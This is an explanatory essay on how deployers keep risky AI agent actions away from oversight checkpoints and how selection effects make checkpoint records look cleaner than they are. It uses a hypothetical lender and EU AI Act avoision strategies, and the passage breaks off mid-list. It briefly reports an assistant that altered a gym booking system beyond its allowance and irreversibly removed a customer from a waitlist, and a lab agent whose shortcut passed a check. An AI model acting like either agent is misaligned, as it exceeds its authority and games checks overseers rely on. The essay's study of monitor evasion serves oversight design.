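# How deployers route risky AI actions around oversight checkpoints

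## Oversight checkpoints and who decides what reaches them

An oversight checkpoint is a point where a person, a program or an outside body reviews, logs or can stop an AI system's action. Checkpoints became a practical concern once organisations began to give AI systems work with direct effects, such as paying out money, sending emails, running new code on a live website or refusing loan applicants. The deployer, meaning the organisation or person that puts the system to use, usually decides which actions pass through a checkpoint and which take effect directly. A checkpoint's record covers only the actions that reached it, so it can show no problems even when risky actions that bypassed it have caused considerable harm.

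AI agents have no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Most agents plan and act over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. A language model breaks the goal into steps, and software tools carry them out by writing to files, calling other companies' services or making payments. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own route to the goal).

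GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a minor incident from August 2026 that shows how ordinary the problem can be. An AI assistant booking gym classes in Australia altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

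### A lender with three agents

An imaginary consumer lender uses AI agents. One writes and sends letters, from payment reminders to notices of default. Another changes account terms such as credit limits, repayment dates and interest rates. A third pays out loans, issues refunds and collects instalments. The lender's one-sentence oversight policy requires a human to approve every "consequential" action.

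Software cannot apply that sentence until somebody turns "consequential" into settings. At this lender, the team that runs the agents did so. Payments above $10,000 and all interest rate increases are gated, meaning they wait at the checkpoint for a person to review them. Everything else skips the checkpoint, including default notices and loan refusal letters, though a borrower who received one would probably call it consequential.

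In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) tells banks that besides considering an agent's capabilities, they have to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. The lender's policy leaves all of that to whoever writes the settings.

### The kinds of checkpoint

The most familiar checkpoint is human approval before an action. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the tightest level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the next, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment or database change, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, which is roughly the lender's level, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying out more than a preset amount. At the loosest, a person only observes, perhaps with an audit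 afterwards. IMDA leaves it to the deploying organisation to define which steps need approval. The approver will struggle to notice a missing action, because the queue shows only what the settings sent there. The engineers who wrote the settings could notice, and so could anyone who compares the list of approvals with the payments ledger.

In automated monitoring, a program takes the reviewer's place. It reads an agent's inputs and outputs while the agent runs, and flags or blocks whatever breaks a rule. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who studied ways to make agents' activity visible, think this works best for clear rules, such as those on banned activities, tool limits, leaks of sensitive information and usage caps. A monitor can also combine the behaviour of many agents that each look harmless alone. The company running the agent normally decides what the monitor reads and what triggers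 it, though an outside service that the agent calls can run its own monitor. Chan and colleagues point out that the company can see every input and output, while the provider of an outside tool sees only the requests that reach that tool. A payment network might catch a strange transfer by the lender's money agent, for example, but it would never see a wrongful default notice.

After an agent has finished, an auditor reconstructs what it did from outputs and records. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an audit they observed in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers had asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly's speed to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average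 speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps.

An audit of the lender that looked only at final balances could miss a good deal in the same way. What an audit can find depends on whoever decided what to log, in how much detail and for how long. Chan and colleagues note that a log may record only actions above a certain level of significance. In that case, somebody has already judged which actions are significant, which is the judgement the auditor came to test. An auditor with only the log will struggle to see what is missing from it.

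Even when a regulator or independent auditor can review AI systems, the regulated company often makes the first decision about which systems they review. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that no regulator has to approve a system's classification before the system goes on sale. The provider, the company that supplies the system, classifies the risk, works out which duties follow and judges whether it has met them. The Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. Classification is hard even for people with no stake in the result. In an expert study of 106 uses of AI, cited in the paper, nearly 40 percent did not fit conclusively into any risk category.

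The Act is even lighter on deployers. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and must either build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as giving the deployer no clear duty to put those measures into practice. Credit is one of the better-covered areas, because a deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and notify the authorities of the results. But lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Authorities can learn of a gap from companies' mandatory disclosures, outside alerts or their own investigations. If a company wrongly classes its system as low-risk, it may never make the disclosures that would expose the mistake, which makes a borrower's complaint much more valuable.

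It also matters when a checkpoint acts. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that work before or during an action, and use "oversight" for review afterwards or at the level of governance. Oversight can detect, repair and deter, but it prevents a harm only if it leads to some form of control. They also treat the choice of what counts as part of a system as a management decision with practical effects. For example, management can describe a factory line with a quality inspector at the end as an automated process under separate inspection, or as a single system that includes a human, even though the machinery is identical. Similarly, the lender could define its system as the money agent and the person who approves large payments, and truthfully report that a human is in the loop, while leaving the letter agent out of that system.

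### Avoidance, neglect and exemption

An action can escape review because someone wanted it to, because nobody thought about it, or because someone decided that review was not worth the trouble.

Avoidance is deliberate only if someone knows that the checkpoint covers an action and arranges for the action to bypass it. For example, a product manager at the lender, tired of waiting two days for sign-off, might have the agent record interest-rate rises as "data corrections", which need no approval.

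An organisation can also let risky actions escape review through neglect, by making a reasonable-sounding decision for convenience and never revisiting it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation sets up an agent to handle procurement approvals and dealings with vendors. "To reduce friction", it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when the agent first goes live. Other agents come to trust this one. An attacker then breaks into a low-risk tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's permissions, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every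 action appears under a trusted name.

A bypass is an action that the checkpoint was meant to cover but that takes effect without passing through it. Avoidance and neglect produce bypasses, but a reasoned exemption does not. For example, the lender might decide that reminder letters with fixed wording can go out unread, because a mistake does little harm and an apology can put it right. These letters are not bypasses, because the lender never meant the checkpoint to cover them.

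From outside, all of these look the same because an action took effect and no one reviewed it. The paperwork is probably the best way to tell them apart. A real exemption should have a reason written down before the first complaint, a named owner and a date for reconsidering it. Exemptions also become outdated. If the lender later lets the letter agent offer settlements on overdue debts, and the old exemption for "letters" still applies, a sound decision has turned into neglect even though no one changed the exemption.

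### The case for letting some actions through

Exempting some actions from review can make a checkpoint stricter, so an unreviewed action is not necessarily a failure. Suppose the lender's agents take 20,000 actions a day and a careful look at each takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 667 hours a day, or 83 people reviewing for eight hours each. If the lender exempts all but the 400 riskiest actions, eight or nine people can spend ten minutes on each of those.

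Real agents can be worse than this sum suggests, because their work takes a long time to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. They criticize how companies arrange oversight, but accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight can be costly enough to undermine the reason for using an agent, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every workflow "impractical at scale". Reviewers who face a constant stream of harmless requests also tend to start approving them without reading.

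Official advice therefore sorts actions by risk, but it does not always draw the line in the same place. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was somewhat more permissive, advising organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding and to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Under the May advice the lender should not have an agent that moves money, but under the July advice it could work up to one, provided that a person approves high-impact or sensitive payments.

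The case for exemptions is weakest where it relies on someone judging risk in advance, usually by category, because an action in a low-risk category can still cause harm. In the procurement example, the attacker came in through a tool that everyone had rated low-risk. This is a reason to sample exempt actions from time to time and to reconsider an exemption when an agent gains new permissions, but not much of a reason to review every action.

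### Why deployers keep actions away from review

A deployer may have several motives for keeping the checkpoint narrow, most of them ordinary. Review causes delay, and companies buy agents largely for speed. Passi and Singh observe that builders market agents on "seamlessness", while oversight needs deliberate points of friction where someone can stop and look. Review also requires expert reviewers, whom the deployer must pay whether or not they find anything.

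Secrecy is harder to judge because it has legitimate uses. Business customers worry about confidential material in an AI company's records, and Chan and colleagues report that some cloud providers have offered to keep no logs for certain customers. This can protect a borrower's bank statements, but it can also leave an auditor with no records to review.

Legal exposure can also give a lender reason to avoid oversight. Once it accepts that its system is high-risk under the EU's rules, it must carry out the rights assessment, notify the authorities and explain the system's role in a decision to the people affected. Classifying the system just outside that category removes these duties. The lender's lawyers may also think that a file of flagged refusals would show a court what the company knew and when.

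These motives matter more because usually only the deployer can decide which actions reach a checkpoint. The deployer knows the work, holds the permissions and chooses the logging, and it may be the only party that sees everything its agents do. A seller can at least see the traffic when a company buys an agent as a service, but not when the company runs a downloadable model on its own machines. Chan and colleagues single out banks that build and run their own agents as a case where outsiders particularly need information.

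Self-interest does push deployers towards some review. A lender that wires $50,000 to the wrong account loses its own money, so it has good reason to require approval for large transfers, whereas a wrongful default notice mostly hurts the borrower. One would expect the lender's checkpoints to be tighter for actions that could lose it money than for actions that could harm other people, and the settings described earlier fit that pattern even though nobody at the lender intended it. The blame for a failure may not fall on those who decided what gets reviewed. Passi and Singh warn that people with the formal job of supervising agents can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb responsibility for failures that others shaped. The employee who approves the lender's payments will be the first person questioned about a failure, despite not having chosen what reaches the queue.

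### Regulatory arbitrage, forum shopping and avoision

Lawyers and economists already have names for some ways of getting around a rule. Regulatory arbitrage is rearranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays the same. For example, the lender might move its agents to a sister company outside the banking rules, which keeps lending to the same people on the same terms. Forum shopping is choosing the court, regulator, auditor or jurisdiction expected to be most favourable, as when the lender hires an auditor with a reputation for never asking to see raw logs. Both are often lawful, and a company can have honest reasons for where it operates and whom it hires.

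Avoision, which falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, is conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, if a rule requires a human to approve every decision to refuse a loan, the lender can have its agent issue "recommendations" to refuse, which another program carries out overnight without human approval.

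## Why reviewed actions can look safe when risky ones go elsewhere

A checkpoint's record can mislead even if every entry is accurate, when the actions reviewed differ systematically from those that are not. This selection effect does not depend on anyone's motives, so neglect can distort the record as much as deliberate avoidance.

### Count coverage and risk-weighted coverage

Count coverage is the share of all actions that pass through the checkpoint:

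count coverage = gated actions ÷ all actions

Risk-weighted coverage is the share of total expected harm that comes from gated actions. An action's expected harm is the probability that it causes harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

risk-weighted coverage = expected harm from gated actions ÷ expected harm from all actions

The harm rate of any group of actions is the number of harms divided by the number of actions. The rates for gated, bypassed and all actions fit together like this:

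overall harm rate = (count coverage × gated harm rate) + ((1 − count coverage) × bypassed harm rate)

The checkpoint's record supplies only the gated harm rate.

Suppose the lender adds an automated monitor intended to cover everything its agents do. The agents take 20,000 actions a day, or 1,000,000 in fifty days. Of these, 10,000 are consequential, such as default notices and loan refusals, and the rest are routine. The monitor receives 95% of the routine actions but only 20% of the consequential ones, because nobody connected it to most of the software that sends notices. Harm follows 0.01% of routine actions and 5% of consequential ones. For simplicity, assume that every harm is the same size and that the monitor only observes actions, without preventing any harm.

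| Actions | Number | Expected harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, routine | 940,500 | 94 | 0.01% |
| Gated, consequential | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| **All gated** | **942,500** | **194** | **0.021%** |
| Bypassed, routine | 49,500 | 5 | 0.01% |
| Bypassed, consequential | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| **All bypassed** | **57,500** | **405** | **0.70%** |
| **All actions** | **1,000,000** | **599** | **0.060%** |

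The monitor reviews 94.25% of actions, but those actions carry only about 32% of the total risk. The harm rate in the monitor's record is about a third of the overall rate, and bypassed actions cause harm 34 times as often as reviewed ones. Each kind of action has the same harm rate whether or not it is reviewed, so the difference comes entirely from riskier kinds of action bypassing the monitor more often.

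The gated harm rate equals the overall harm rate multiplied by risk-weighted coverage and divided by count coverage, so the record is representative only when the two kinds of coverage are equal. If a checkpoint concentrates on risky actions, its recorded harm rate will be higher than the overall rate. Suppose the lender instead has people review 400 actions a day, or 20,000 over the fifty days, including all 10,000 consequential ones. Count coverage falls to 2%, while risk-weighted coverage rises to 84%. The harm rate among gated actions is now 2.5%, about 120 times the figure in the monitor's record, although the same agents are doing the same things. Anyone who compared the two arrangements by count coverage and recorded harm would wrongly choose the monitor, which covers less of the risk.

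Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made by customers of the company's Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Calls that appeared to have no human in the loop outnumbered the irreversible ones by more than thirty to one, so the 73% figure could be correct whether people checked every irreversible action or none of them.

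Anthropic also found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This difference is in the same direction as the worked case, although complex tasks are not necessarily harmful. It could also have innocent explanations, since complex tasks have more steps to approve, and experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. The measurements have errors in both directions, because the classifier sometimes detected a human who was not there, and Anthropic could not see reviews that customers carried out later in their own systems.

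### Bounds on the overall harm rate

Suppose the lender knows how many actions bypassed its monitor but nothing about their results. It can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates of harm. If none of the 57,500 bypassed actions caused harm, the overall rate is 194 in 1,000,000, or 0.019%. If all of them did, it is 57,694 in 1,000,000, or 5.8%. Without further assumptions, the lender cannot rule out any rate in between.

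In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988), the economist Charles Manski worked out this kind of bound for data with missing outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the upper and lower bounds equals the share of cases that nobody observed. In his example, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis in December 1985. Six months later they found 64 of them, and 21 of those had a home. The share of all 106 men with a home was therefore between 20% (if none of the missing 42 had one) and 59% (if all of them did).

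The range Manski considered informative is informative for common outcomes, but much less so for rare ones. The lender's range is under six percentage points wide, but its upper end is 280 times the harm rate in the monitor's record. To bring the upper end below 0.1% with the same gated harm rate, the lender would need count coverage of about 99.92%. It would also need a reliable count of the actions that bypassed the monitor, because it cannot calculate an upper bound without one.

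Assumptions can narrow the range, but their direction matters. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addresses a similar problem. Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by April 6, 2020, so the test results alone showed almost nothing about the other 99.5%. Because testing sites mostly accepted people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person, Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. After allowing for inaccurate tests, they put the Illinois infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

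The equivalent assumption for the lender would be that bypassed actions are no more harmful than gated ones. This gives a narrow range, from 0.019% to 0.021%, which excludes the true rate of 0.060%. If risky actions tend to bypass the monitor, that assumption is hard to justify, and it is more reasonable to assume that bypassed actions are at least as harmful as gated ones. Doing so raises the lower bound from 0.019% to 0.021% and leaves the upper bound at 5.8%.

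A limit on the strength of the selection is more useful. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) narrowed the COVID bounds by limiting how selective testing could have been, which ruled out "flu-like" fatality rates at an early stage. If the lender had good reason to think bypassed actions were between 1 and 50 times as likely to be harmful as gated ones, its overall rate of harmful actions would lie between 0.021% and 0.079%. The evidence for this range would have to come from outside the monitor's record, for instance from one of the methods for finding missing actions.

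### Which disputes reach a court

Court records pose the same problem, and legal scholars have argued about it for four decades. Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that disputes that go to trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes, because parties settle some kinds more readily than others.

In their model, every dispute has a position on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff would win every case on one side of the standard and lose every case on the other. Neither party knows the exact position, so each estimates it with some error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

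P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) ÷ J

where P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of that chance, C and S are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement, and J is the damages at stake. If the inequality fails, some settlement suits both of them better than a trial.

The two sides in a lawsuit disagree most about the plaintiff's chance of winning when the case is close. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, which implies a 50% chance of winning. The defendant places it one standard deviation lower, which implies a 16% chance, so the gap is 34 percentage points. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the chances would be 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points. If the extra cost of going to trial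 instead of settling equals a fifth of the damages, the close case goes to trial and the clear one settles.

Priest and Klein concluded from this that as the parties get better at predicting results, only very close cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them. If both sides have equal stakes, this happens whatever the law is and however strong the original disputes were. Nobody could then infer anything about the law from the share of trials that plaintiffs win.

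That part of the argument has held up less well. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that the win rate approaches 50% under the original assumptions, but only as prediction errors approach zero. In real litigation, those errors are far from zero. Priest and Klein had inferred from a 1% trial rate that 99% of cases settle, but judges end many cases on motions without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the US and often 20% or lower elsewhere. Nearly all studies that test for a 50% win rate fail to find it.

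Other models explain settlement by what one side knows and the other doesn't. Suppose the defendant knows how strong the case is but the plaintiff doesn't, and the plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Defendants who expect to lose will tend to accept, so those who go to trial win more often than defendants would if every case were tried. This is probably a closer match for AI oversight than the original model, because the deployer usually knows more about an action than the reviewer does and can submit the actions it expects to pass review.

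Direct tests of selection are rare because they need information about cases that never reached trial. Klerman and Lee describe two good ones. In the first, Studdert and Mello had experts read malpractice claim files, including those of settled claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of those without an error. In the second, Klerman used a change in thirteenth-century English criminal procedure, when judges began taking jury verdicts despite private settlements. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had.

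The two results point in opposite directions, since malpractice trials would make doctors look more careful than they were and the medieval trials would make defendants look guiltier. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, by Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), found that settlements and trial awards in New York had very similar averages and distributions. It suggests that selection effects there may be small or nonexistent, though it also shows that models with selection can fit the same data.

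A record shaped by selection can still be useful. Siegelman and Donohue expected weaker employment discrimination cases to reach court during recessions, when dismissed workers struggle to find new jobs and have more reason to sue. Plaintiffs did win less often then, so the win rate carried some information about the quality of cases. Similarly, if the harm rate recorded at the lender's checkpoint doubles while its routing stays the same, something has probably gone wrong with its agents, even though neither the old rate nor the new one is a fair estimate of the overall rate.

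### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers meet this problem when they test a predictive model on the results of past decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court can see whether released defendants fail to return, but it can't learn whether detained defendants would have, so the "label" (the outcome a model should predict) is missing for them. Medical researchers have known a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, so those patients' results can misstate how accurate a cheaper test is for everyone.

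Lenders have the same difficulty because they see repayments only from people they approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a credit algorithm's accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Developers can't easily solve this by collecting better data of the same kind. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new one is supposed to improve.

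In the worked case, suppose a monitor detects 90% of the harms from routine actions but only 30% of those from consequential ones. It would detect 59% of the harms when the lender tests it on gated actions, but only 31% on the bypassed actions. The lender might reasonably buy the monitor based on the first figure and then connect it to the notice software, where it would perform much worse.

The lender could sometimes correct for this. If it knows that 5% of the consequential actions it observed caused harm, and that there were 10,000 such actions in all, it can estimate 500 harms from them, add the 99 from routine actions and recover the true total of 599. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which methods like this give a single answer. Among cases that look alike in the record, the missing ones must not differ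 systematically from the observed ones, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed, which is called overlap.

Both conditions can easily fail at a checkpoint. If no default notices reach the monitor, there is no overlap, and the lender has no reviewed notices to scale up. If a product manager holds back the notices that look most doubtful, the notices the monitor sees are safer than the rest, even though the record describes them all the same way. The same problem arises when judges act on information missing from the court file. In that situation, the paper gives bounds on certain measures of error instead of a single estimate.

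Harm from an AI action that bypasses the checkpoint can often be discovered by looking outside the checkpoint's record. A borrower who receives a wrongful default notice may complain, and a bad payment still appears in the ledger. AI oversight has this advantage over bail, where a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so there is no outcome to observe. Actions that reviewers block are closer to the bail case, because nobody finds out whether a blocked payment would have done harm.

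### Three explanations for a clean record

Suppose the lender's checkpoint can now stop actions, and its record shows almost no harm for a year. The agents may be safe. Review may be working, either because reviewers block harmful actions or because staff stop having the agents attempt them. Or the harmful actions may be taking effect without passing through the checkpoint. Clean records that companies publish, such as the bias audits of hiring software in New York City, leave the same doubt.

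The most useful measure is total harm across all channels before and after the checkpoint started. The figures have to come from a source that the checkpoint does not control, such as borrowers' complaints or reversed payments. If the agents were safe all along, total harm will have been low both before and after. If review works, total harm will have fallen. If harmful actions moved to other channels, total harm will have stayed about the same while the checkpoint's own figure improved. Switching to a better AI model in the same month would confuse this comparison, so it would help if the lender started the checkpoint in some branches earlier than in others.

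Checking a random sample of bypassed actions is faster but answers a narrower question. In the worked case, a sample of 1,000 would contain about seven harms, whereas it would usually contain none if bypassed actions were as safe as gated ones. Finding that many harms would rule out the explanation that the agents are safe, but it would not show that the checkpoint caused harmful actions to move elsewhere, because they may always have gone through the unwatched channel.

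To settle that, the lender could count consequential actions in its ledger and letter logs over time. Displacement means that an activity moves from a watched channel to an unwatched one because of the watching. In both displacement and deterrence, fewer consequential actions reach the checkpoint, but the total stays about the same under displacement and falls under deterrence. Research on mergers between US dialysis companies makes a similar comparison between deals the companies had to report in advance and exempt deals.

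Any of these checks is more convincing when the people being checked don't expect it. The thirteenth-century verdicts are good evidence partly because the parties had settled without expecting a jury to hear the case anyway. An unannounced review of actions that have already bypassed the checkpoint has the same advantage, since nobody has had time to reroute them.

### When a stricter checkpoint raises total harm

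A stricter checkpoint can improve its own record while making things worse overall. In a variant of the worked case, the checkpoint stops half of the harms from the consequential actions it receives and none from the routine ones. The lender then demands more paperwork and a longer wait. Reviewers now stop 80% of the harms from the consequential actions they review, but the delay annoys staff, who move 1,500 of the 2,000 gated consequential actions to channels without review.

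| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions reaching the checkpoint | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share of their harms that reviewers stop | 50% | 80% |
| Harms among gated actions | 144 | 99 |
| Harms among bypassed actions | 405 | 480 |
| **Total harms** | **549** | **579** |

The harm rate among gated actions falls by nearly a third, and count coverage barely changes, from 94.25% to 94.1%. But total harm rises by 30, because the new checkpoint receives so few of the risky actions that it prevents only 20 harms, down from 50 under the old one.

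The harm that a checkpoint prevents depends on the share of risky actions that reach it, multiplied by the share of their harm that it stops. With the improvement from 50% to 80%, up to 750 of the lender's 2,000 consequential actions could bypass the checkpoint without raising total harm above its earlier level. That number would be lower if the most dangerous actions were rerouted first, which seems likely if staff expect them to fail review.

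*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this kind of feedback formally. A decision-maker publishes a rule, the population changes in response, and the decision-maker learns outcomes only for the cases the rule accepted. The paper describes using the accepted cases alone as a "naive solution". A lender that adjusted its checkpoint every quarter using only the gated harm rate would be doing much the same thing. It would count the stricter rules as a success and might well tighten them again.

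The stricter rules could still be worthwhile if they made staff drop some of the missing actions. Each consequential action dropped removes a 5% chance of harm, so total harm would return to its old level if staff dropped 600 of the 1,500 and rerouted the other 900, and would fall below that level if they dropped more. The checkpoint's record would be identical in all these cases, so the lender would have to search its ledger and letter logs for the 1,500 missing actions.

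## Describing an AI system so that the rule does not apply

A company can avoid a checkpoint without rerouting any of an AI system's actions if it describes the system as something the rule doesn't cover. Legal duties usually depend on how a system is described, and the company that builds or uses the system usually writes the description. If a lender's paperwork calls its AI loan agent a "decision-support tool", an authority that supervises automated decisions may never ask about it, even though applicants get the same refusals as before.

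### Scope, exemptions and categories

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways companies might practise avoision under the EU's AI Act and groups them by how much of the Act still applies afterwards. A company that successfully argues that it falls outside the Act's scope has no duties under it. An exemption removes some or all of the duties, and a lighter category removes only the heaviest.

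| Target | What a company might do under the AI Act | Precedent from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Put a person or simple rule-based software between the AI and the result, then argue that the whole is not an "AI system" | When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead |
| Exemptions | Label commercial work as scientific research, or release a model as "open source" in a form that few others can use | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from whaling limits |
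| Categories | Present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model, or leave risky uses out of its stated purpose | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, which faced lighter environmental rules |

Most of the strategies in the AI column are hypothetical. A strategy qualified for the catalogue if it obeyed the letter of the Act, defeated its purpose and made economic sense, even if nobody had used it. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the Act, which was new and which courts had yet to interpret, so they often relied on precedents from other fields and countries. Those precedents are decent evidence that companies look for such routes, but weaker evidence that a European authority would accept the argument. In one of them, American companies claimed a research defence to patent infringement while pursuing revenue, and lost in court.

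The incentive is easier to document. According to estimates cited in the paper, compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Openly ignoring the Act is risky because its largest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company that can obey the Act's wording and still escape its duties avoids both the compliance costs and the fines.

Companies can also redescribe themselves as deployers, since the Act places lighter obligations on deployers than on providers. A bank that buys a model might adapt it with written prompts instead of further training, so that it can deny making the "substantial modification" that would turn it into a provider. Microsoft made a comparable argument under data protection law when it said that a school, not Microsoft, was responsible for telling students about their data. Developers of large general-purpose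 models can instead publish only the benchmarks on which a model looks weak, or keep its training under a computing-power threshold.

### The nominal human decision-maker

Adding a person is probably the easiest way to change a system's description. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and designed to operate with some degree of autonomy. A company could claim that a tool that only advises an employee has no autonomy and so falls outside the definition. Yew and colleagues call this a human "veneer", and cite an argument that companies can sometimes avoid US medical-device rules by placing a clinician at the output end of a device. People tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI, so the veneer may do little to reduce the risk of harm.

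This reading of the definition looks weak, because the definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system, which seems to cover a tool that only recommends. According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement alone also cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because the class depends on the system's intended purpose. But the nature and degree of that involvement can support a claim that the system does only limited or preparatory work, which can take it out of the class. Companies therefore still have a reason to put a person at the end of the process and to describe that person's role generously.

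Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed that AI laws apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. Yew and colleagues note that this might let Workday argue that combining several AI signals does not count as "controlling".

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in December 2023, in a data protection case about credit scores (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave a broad outline but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

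The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to SCHUFA, it did the automated processing but the lender made the decision, possibly with an employee involved. Article 22 might then not apply to either of them.

The Court rejected that account. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which was plainly automated. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the German court had found, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was poor. The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

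It also reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the rule could be circumvented and people would lose protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling makes a score's legal status depend on how the recipient uses it, which a company cannot change by rewording a contract. But the ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle what the AI Act's terms mean. It also does not ban scoring, since Article 22 allows automated decisions in some circumstances, with safeguards. The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly".

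A lender whose loan officers sign off on an AI agent's recommendations could check its records to see whether the officers are making the decisions. If they accept 98% of the agent's recommended refusals, the agent is probably deciding, though a careful officer and a good agent would also agree most of the time. A better test would have officers decide a sample of applications before they see the recommendation. If they then refuse far fewer people, their sign-off in the ordinary process is a formality.

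### The research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Yew and colleagues point out that this wording doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. Some scholars argue that a company claiming the exemption should publish its results, because the EU wants research to be open, but the Act does not require this. A company could keep its findings secret, hold on to scarce researchers and patents, and accept the Act's duties only once it was ready to sell.

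The lender would struggle to use the research exemption for an agent that refuses real applicants, because calling the first year a "pilot study" would not make research the agent's sole purpose. A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exemption for free and open-source systems would not help either, because it does not cover high-risk uses.

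The more plausible problem arises earlier, when research ends up in a product. The same team often works on both research and products, and datasets released only for research have been used commercially, sometimes deliberately. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could move work into its research department knowing that some of it will probably end up in products, and avoid finding out which. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from poor record-keeping. Research is even harder to separate from product use at AI developers that use their newest models internally.

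### Judging one's own system under Article 6(3)

The AI Act contains an official procedure for declaring that a system on its high-risk list is not high-risk after all. The list, in the Act's Annex III, includes certain uses in areas such as education, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that it covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Under Article 6(3), a listed system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, illustrated here with the lender's work:

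- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as copying figures from scanned payslips into a form.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a letter that an officer has drafted.
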